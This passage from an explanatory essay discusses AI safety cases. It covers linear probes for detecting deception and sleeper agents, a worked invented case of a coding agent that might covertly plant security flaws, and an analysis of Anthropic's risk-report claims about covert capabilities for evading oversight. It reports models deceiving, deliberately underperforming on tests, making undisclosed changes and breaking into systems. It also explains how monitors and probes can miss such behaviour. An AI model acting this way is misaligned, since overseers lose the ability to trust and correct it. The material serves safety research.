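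The history of breeding supports much of this, but breeders also gained a great deal from reading DNA, so it doesn't support ignoring the inside of a model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also prefer methods that read activations, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about how detailed an explanation needs to be.

As the CD163 pigs show, their argument is weakest when someone wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model and know that it won't return by another route. That requires knowing which parts of the model produce the ability, and prediction alone won't provide that knowledge.

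According to Barez and colleagues, it is "largely untested" whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, though many researchers assume it does. They also warn against overstating negative results. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. The team should report which parts it examined and how, and should not claim that the model has no such circuit.

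A largely untested claim may still be true. Natural language autoencoders helped to find the cause of the unwanted Russian answers, and the persona feature gave a warning before misaligned answers appeared. But neither result measures how many harmful failures a developer would prevent by spending money on these methods instead of better tests.

### Using a probe on an unfamiliar kind of deception

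The probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses came from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the probes on simple material, such as statements that a 70-billion-parameter model made when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on different situations, including one where the model concealed insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes therefore transferred to some kinds of deception they had not been trained on.

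An even simpler probe worked on Anthropic's "sleeper agents", the models with hidden triggers. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues compared a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference predicted when the hidden behaviour was about to appear, with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted that behaviour themselves, and they suggested that this might have made it unusually easy to detect.

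Other kinds of lie are harder to detect. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar and colleagues collected more than 70,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models, covering different reasons for lying and different subjects. The detection methods they tried, including a probe, consistently missed some types of lie. The methods did worst when a reader couldn't have identified the lie from the conversation alone, which is where an assessor most needs help.

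A small calculation shows how much this matters. After a model has passed many ordinary tests, suppose there is still a 5.9% chance that it hides a harmful tendency, as in the earlier example of an assessor whose tests had stopped being informative. The assessor now runs a probe that gives a false alarm on 1% of models without the tendency. The result depends on how often the probe detects this particular kind of hiding:

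| Chance that the probe detects it | Chance of hiding if the probe gives no alarm | Chance of hiding if it gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 86% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 76% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 38% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

An alarm is worth investigating even if the probe would catch only one case of deception in ten. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the probe is good at detecting the kind of deception in question, and nobody has measured that for an unknown kind. The calculation also assumes a false alarm rate. A probe may respond to deception as a subject, for instance when a model is summarising a crime novel, so the developer should measure false alarms on the sort of text the model will handle.

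Developers can roughly estimate how well a probe would detect an unfamiliar kind of deception by holding out whole categories from its training. For example, they could train it on false statements of fact and role-played lies, then test it on models that deliberately underperform. If they repeat this with each category in turn, the worst result is a better guide than the average, though a new kind of deception could still be unlike any they tested.

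Developers should also keep at least one probe out of training. If a developer rewards a model for low scores on a deception probe, the scores may fall because the model deceives less, or because its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects the deception. A second probe that played no part in the training may help distinguish the two, unless the same changes have disabled it too.

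## Writing the safety argument and stating its limits

Test results become a safety case only when someone states what they are meant to prove. Safety engineers start from the harm a system could cause. According to Feakins and colleagues, they usually define the system and its setting, list the hazards (possible sources of harm), estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide how much risk to accept. They build the safety argument from that work and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. A team that skips these steps may produce what critics call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision without scrutinising it.

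Each check on a model's behaviour supports a different part of the safety argument. Forecasts suggest which abilities to test for, and tests for side effects reveal unintended hazards to include. Tests in new conditions show where a claim applies. Sampling provides a failure rate, and measurements of evaluation awareness indicate how far to trust that rate.

A safety argument can easily leave out the reasoning that connects results to claims. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework that gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. An argument is needed because a model could fail every hacking exercise in a test set and still be dangerous, if the exercises were too unlike a real attack.

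### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What behaviour can show | Assumption that carries the weight | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One genuine success proves it | The success was not a cheat or a leaked answer | Little |
| The model cannot do X | Skilled testers failed to get X from it | The testers drew out its full ability | Signs that the model is holding back |
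| A known failure happens less often than a stated rate | An upper bound on the rate | The tests resemble real use, and the checker recognises the failure | Warnings of failures the checker missed, and a measure of suspected tests |
| The model has no hidden objective | It did not act on one in the tests | It would have done so in at least one of them | A separate chance of detection, if the method works on that kind of objective |

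Even for the first kind of claim, someone has to read the record of the run to rule out cheating.

It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, especially for the newest models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks didn't set one, because the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the existing trend. This judgement is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a clear failure on a test would be.

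A developer has a stronger case that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model fails at something much easier than the dangerous task. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model can't complete three of them even with an expert's help. Moderate flaws in the test would not overturn the conclusion that the model can't do all ten alone, although deliberate underperformance by the model might.

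The 3/n bound works for a known failure but not for a hidden objective, because the model may act on that objective only outside tests.

### An invented case: a coding agent inside a company

Companies already face this sort of decision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The following case is much simpler and entirely invented, including the numbers.

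A payments company wants a coding agent to handle 18,000 small programming tasks a month. The agent runs on a model that the company rents from an AI developer. It works alone in an isolated copy of the company's code, and an engineer reviews every change before it goes live. The company worries that the agent might change things outside its task without mentioning it, access customer data, or deliberately plant a security flaw. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents made covert changes.

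**Claim 1: on tasks of under two hours, the agent makes an undisclosed change outside its task less than once in 1,000 tasks.** The company chose this limit before testing because its engineers could find and repair about 18 such changes a month. It replayed 6,000 past tasks and found no failures. To measure how many failures its checkers missed, it hid 100 undisclosed changes among the results, and the checkers found 80. The upper bound is therefore 3/(0.8 × 6,000), or one in 1,600 tasks, which is at most about 11 undisclosed changes a month. If the checkers catch only 70%, the bound is one in 1,400, still within the limit.

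The company had also held back 400 longer tasks and predicted at most one failure among them. It found three, a rate of 0.75%, so it restricted the claim to shorter tasks. The assumption most likely to fail is that future tasks will resemble past ones, since engineers who come to trust the agent may give it vaguer and harder jobs. *Verdict: accepted for tasks of under two hours.*

**Claim 2: the agent cannot reach customers' data from its workspace.** Security staff told the agent to try to reach the data and gave it hints. It failed in all 300 attempts, each lasting up to eight hours. By the usual formula, the chance of success per attempt is below 1%. That figure is little use, because every attempt used the same network and the same model, and a 1% chance of exposing customers' data would be far too high anyway.

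The design of the company's network provides better evidence. No connection runs from the workspace to the data, and the company stores the passwords on other machines. Its engineers can inspect both barriers, and they have a mechanistic understanding of the network, though not of the model.

The weak point is whether the real network matches the design, which it did not in Anthropic's hacking exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and with it a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. *Verdict: accepted, provided that an automatic check tries the forbidden connections every day.*

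**Claim 3: the agent has no hidden aim to plant security flaws.** The agent planted none in 40 differently designed tests that gave it an opportunity. After these, the company puts the chance of a hidden aim at 2%, which is partly a guess. The AI developer also runs a deception probe, which gives no alarm. On the kind of deception it handles worst, this probe detects 30% of cases, with a 1% false alarm rate. The chance of a hidden aim falls only from 2% to 1.4%. *Verdict: rejected as written.*

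The company replaces it with a claim it can test: if the agent starts planting flaws, reviewers will soon catch one, and the company will stop the agent. Testers hide 200 flaws in ordinary changes, and reviewers catch 168, or 84%. If each flaw has the same chance of detection, an average of 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 flaws get through before the first catch. But if reviewers correct each flaw they catch and let the agent continue, there is an 83% chance that at least one of ten flaws gets through.

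So the new claim depends on what happens after a catch. The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers will recognise a planted flaw as a possible attack, when it may look like an honest mistake. The agent's flaws could also be subtler than the testers'. *Verdict: accepted on two conditions. The company pauses the agent after every serious flaw and rechecks its earlier work, and it keeps the agent away from the code that moves money, where a single missed flaw would cost too much.*

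The payments company should report the three verdicts separately, because averaging them would let the strong network evidence obscure the weak evidence on hidden aims. After an exploratory review of public evidence on ten models, *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends that AI evaluations in general not combine capability, robustness of behaviour and openness about governance into a single safety score.

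### When the argument expires

The invented case covers one version of the model, working alone on tasks of under two hours, with its present tools and with human review of every change. It lapses after six months, or earlier if any of these things happen:

| Event | What the company has to test again |
|---|---|
| The AI developer releases a larger model, changes the training method or trains the model further | All three claims |
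| The agent gets a new tool or network connection | Claims 1 and 2 |
| Agents become able to message each other | All three claims, with several agents at once |
| The agent mentions being tested in 5% of replayed tasks, up from 1% | Claim 1, with a measurement of how much the suspicion changes its behaviour |
| Reviewers catch fewer than 80% of hidden flaws in a monthly trial | Claim 3 |

Because the company rents the model, it needs a contract that requires the AI developer to announce every update. Otherwise the first event could happen without the company knowing.

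Developers have begun to state such limits in their own safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models too, within a specified scope. Anthropic (2025) did not extend it to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

Safeguards that were adequate for earlier models can also be inadequate for a more capable one. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a release in November 2026 because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for the new model. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

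Sometimes a condition of the safety argument is false from the start and nobody notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access. A list of events that end the argument would not have caught this, because nothing had changed, so someone had to check that the safeguard was running.

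### What Anthropic's August 2026 case rests on

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is among the newest from any frontier developer. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, which depend on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim by Anthropic | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Behavioural tests, with some internal evidence |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Observed behaviour |
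| 3. Severe, unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Behaviour of earlier and current models, and experience with training processes |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment limited to particular contexts is low | Similar to claim 3, with less confidence |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment would probably be mitigated | Monitoring, isolation and review of code changes |
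| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown, widespread misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Monitoring, and the limits on covert capabilities in claim 1 |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Expert judgement |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Judgement about how hard it would be and who would try |

None of the eight claims rests mainly on internal evidence, though it contributes to claim 1 and probably to the alignment assessments behind claim 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, lists interpretability as one source of evidence for alignment, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of use and external testing.

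Claim 1 matters most. A covert capability here means an ability to get around the oversight Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something harmful without any sign of it in the written reasoning. If models are bad at this, seeing no plotting is good evidence that there is none. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts many of the other claims would fail if claim 1 were false. The evidence for claim 1 comes largely from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to manipulate. Even so, thezvi thinks the claim is probably true of present models.

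Part of the argument for claim 5 resembles the payments company's replacement claim. The argument is that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic would probably detect one and respond. thezvi objects that the dangerous attempts might look like the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. This objection is persuasive because detecting an attempt helps only if someone recognises that it is dangerous. Anthropic also failed to notice for months that its models had broken into real systems.

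Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

Outside reviewers could check only part of the case. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

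People can also agree about the risk but disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low in July but thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had changed the wording of that threshold since its previous risk report. According to Anthropic (2026), three new versions of the policy containing its thresholds took effect between 29 April and 8 July. A safety case should therefore name the version of the policy it uses, just as it names the version of the model.

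### What California and the EU ask for

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit before release. Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in response and assessed Mythos 5 under both that framework and its voluntary policy.

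Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

Neither set of rules requires a safety case in the engineering sense or specifies how to prove that a model has no hidden objective. A developer can comply by documenting a careful process, even if nobody outside the company can confirm the conclusion.

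### Can behavioural tests support what governments want to know?

Seth and Sankarapu call this distance between what rules presume and what outsiders can verify the "audit gap". They argue that behavioural tests, however good, cannot establish that a model has no hidden objectives, and that interpretability is not mature enough to do so alone. They call a safety claim "fragile", though it may still be true, if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

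Their reading of the law relies heavily on inference. By their account, SB 53 explicitly requires transparency and incident reports, and they infer that such reports are meaningful only if developers can characterise catastrophic risks well. They acknowledge that regulators may have chosen to require a sound process because nobody can verify the outcome. Of the 21 laws and policies they surveyed, they checked only 4 against the original text. It is therefore safer to say that these rules invite claims nobody can verify than that they require them.

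They also sort claims into four types, without giving a scoring method or any measurements behind the ratings. Some fit the experimental evidence better than others:

| Claim type | Seth and Sankarapu on behavioural evidence | Seth and Sankarapu on mechanistic evidence | How this compares with other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias or fragility | Sufficient | Not needed | True only for the tested conditions, since a different set-up can change the results |
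| A capability is present | Sufficient | Not needed | Well supported, once someone has ruled out cheating |
| No hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed | The first rating is well supported, the second less so |
| No deception | Insufficient | Needed | Much the same. Probes have caught nearly all examples of some kinds of deception and missed others |

The word "needed" is doubtful because the table covers only two kinds of evidence, behavioural tests and examination of the model's internals. Searching the training data, which exposed planted aims in the auditing games, is neither. This is a reason to ask developers for training records as well as probe scores.

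The table also has no row for the absence of a capability, although Seth and Sankarapu list limits on catastrophic capability among the things governments want developers to establish. Such an absence is hard to place in their division, because the strength of the behavioural argument depends on how easy the task the model failed was.

Defenders of behavioural evaluation reply that safety cases with good tests already give regulators usable estimates of risk, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree when a claim can be divided into things people can measure. But engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI systems fail, and physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. The reply is right about claims like the payments company's first one, but it doesn't help with the third, which is about a hidden aim.

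According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. Both sides object to documents written to defend a decision already made.

Other critics prefer to rely on control, which means designing the system around the model to limit harm even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu rightly say that control provides evidence about the safeguards but not about the model. But a company deciding whether to use an agent often cares more about preventing harm than about the agent's aims. The payments company got further by restricting what its agent could access than by trying to prove that the agent was well-intentioned. Control works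 less well as models become better at defeating safeguards, and for uses that require giving them a great deal of access.

Some sceptics think interpretability is too immature to be worth including in regulation, and others say the real obstacle is that outsiders lack access to models. Seth and Sankarapu answer both with a voluntary trial, in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

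- a probe with an AUC of at least 0.95 on situations kept out of its training
- an experiment in which disabling particular parts of the model changes the behaviour by a stated amount
- a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would repeat each one on secure hardware and publish the results, including failures. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

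The objection they take most seriously is that this would replace one kind of fragile assurance with another, since a probe can give reproducible results without measuring anything important for safety. They hope that agreement among three methods will reduce this danger. The trial is also limited to claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases. Their example is whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. That claim is worth checking, but it concerns a known behaviour, and the trial would not show whether the same methods could rule out a hidden objective that nobody has described.

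Seth and Sankarapu say governments should ask developers to prove less if internal evidence can't be made reproducible. Some evaluators already limit their claims this way. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) addresses whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

Claiming less makes a safety case more honest, but it doesn't make the model safer. If a developer drops the claim that its model has no hidden objective, the model may still have one, and someone still has to decide what it may do in the meantime. The payments company kept its agent away from the code that moves money. A regulator could similarly require tighter limits on a model's access wherever its developer can't support the broader claim. That would also give developers a reason to look for better evidence.
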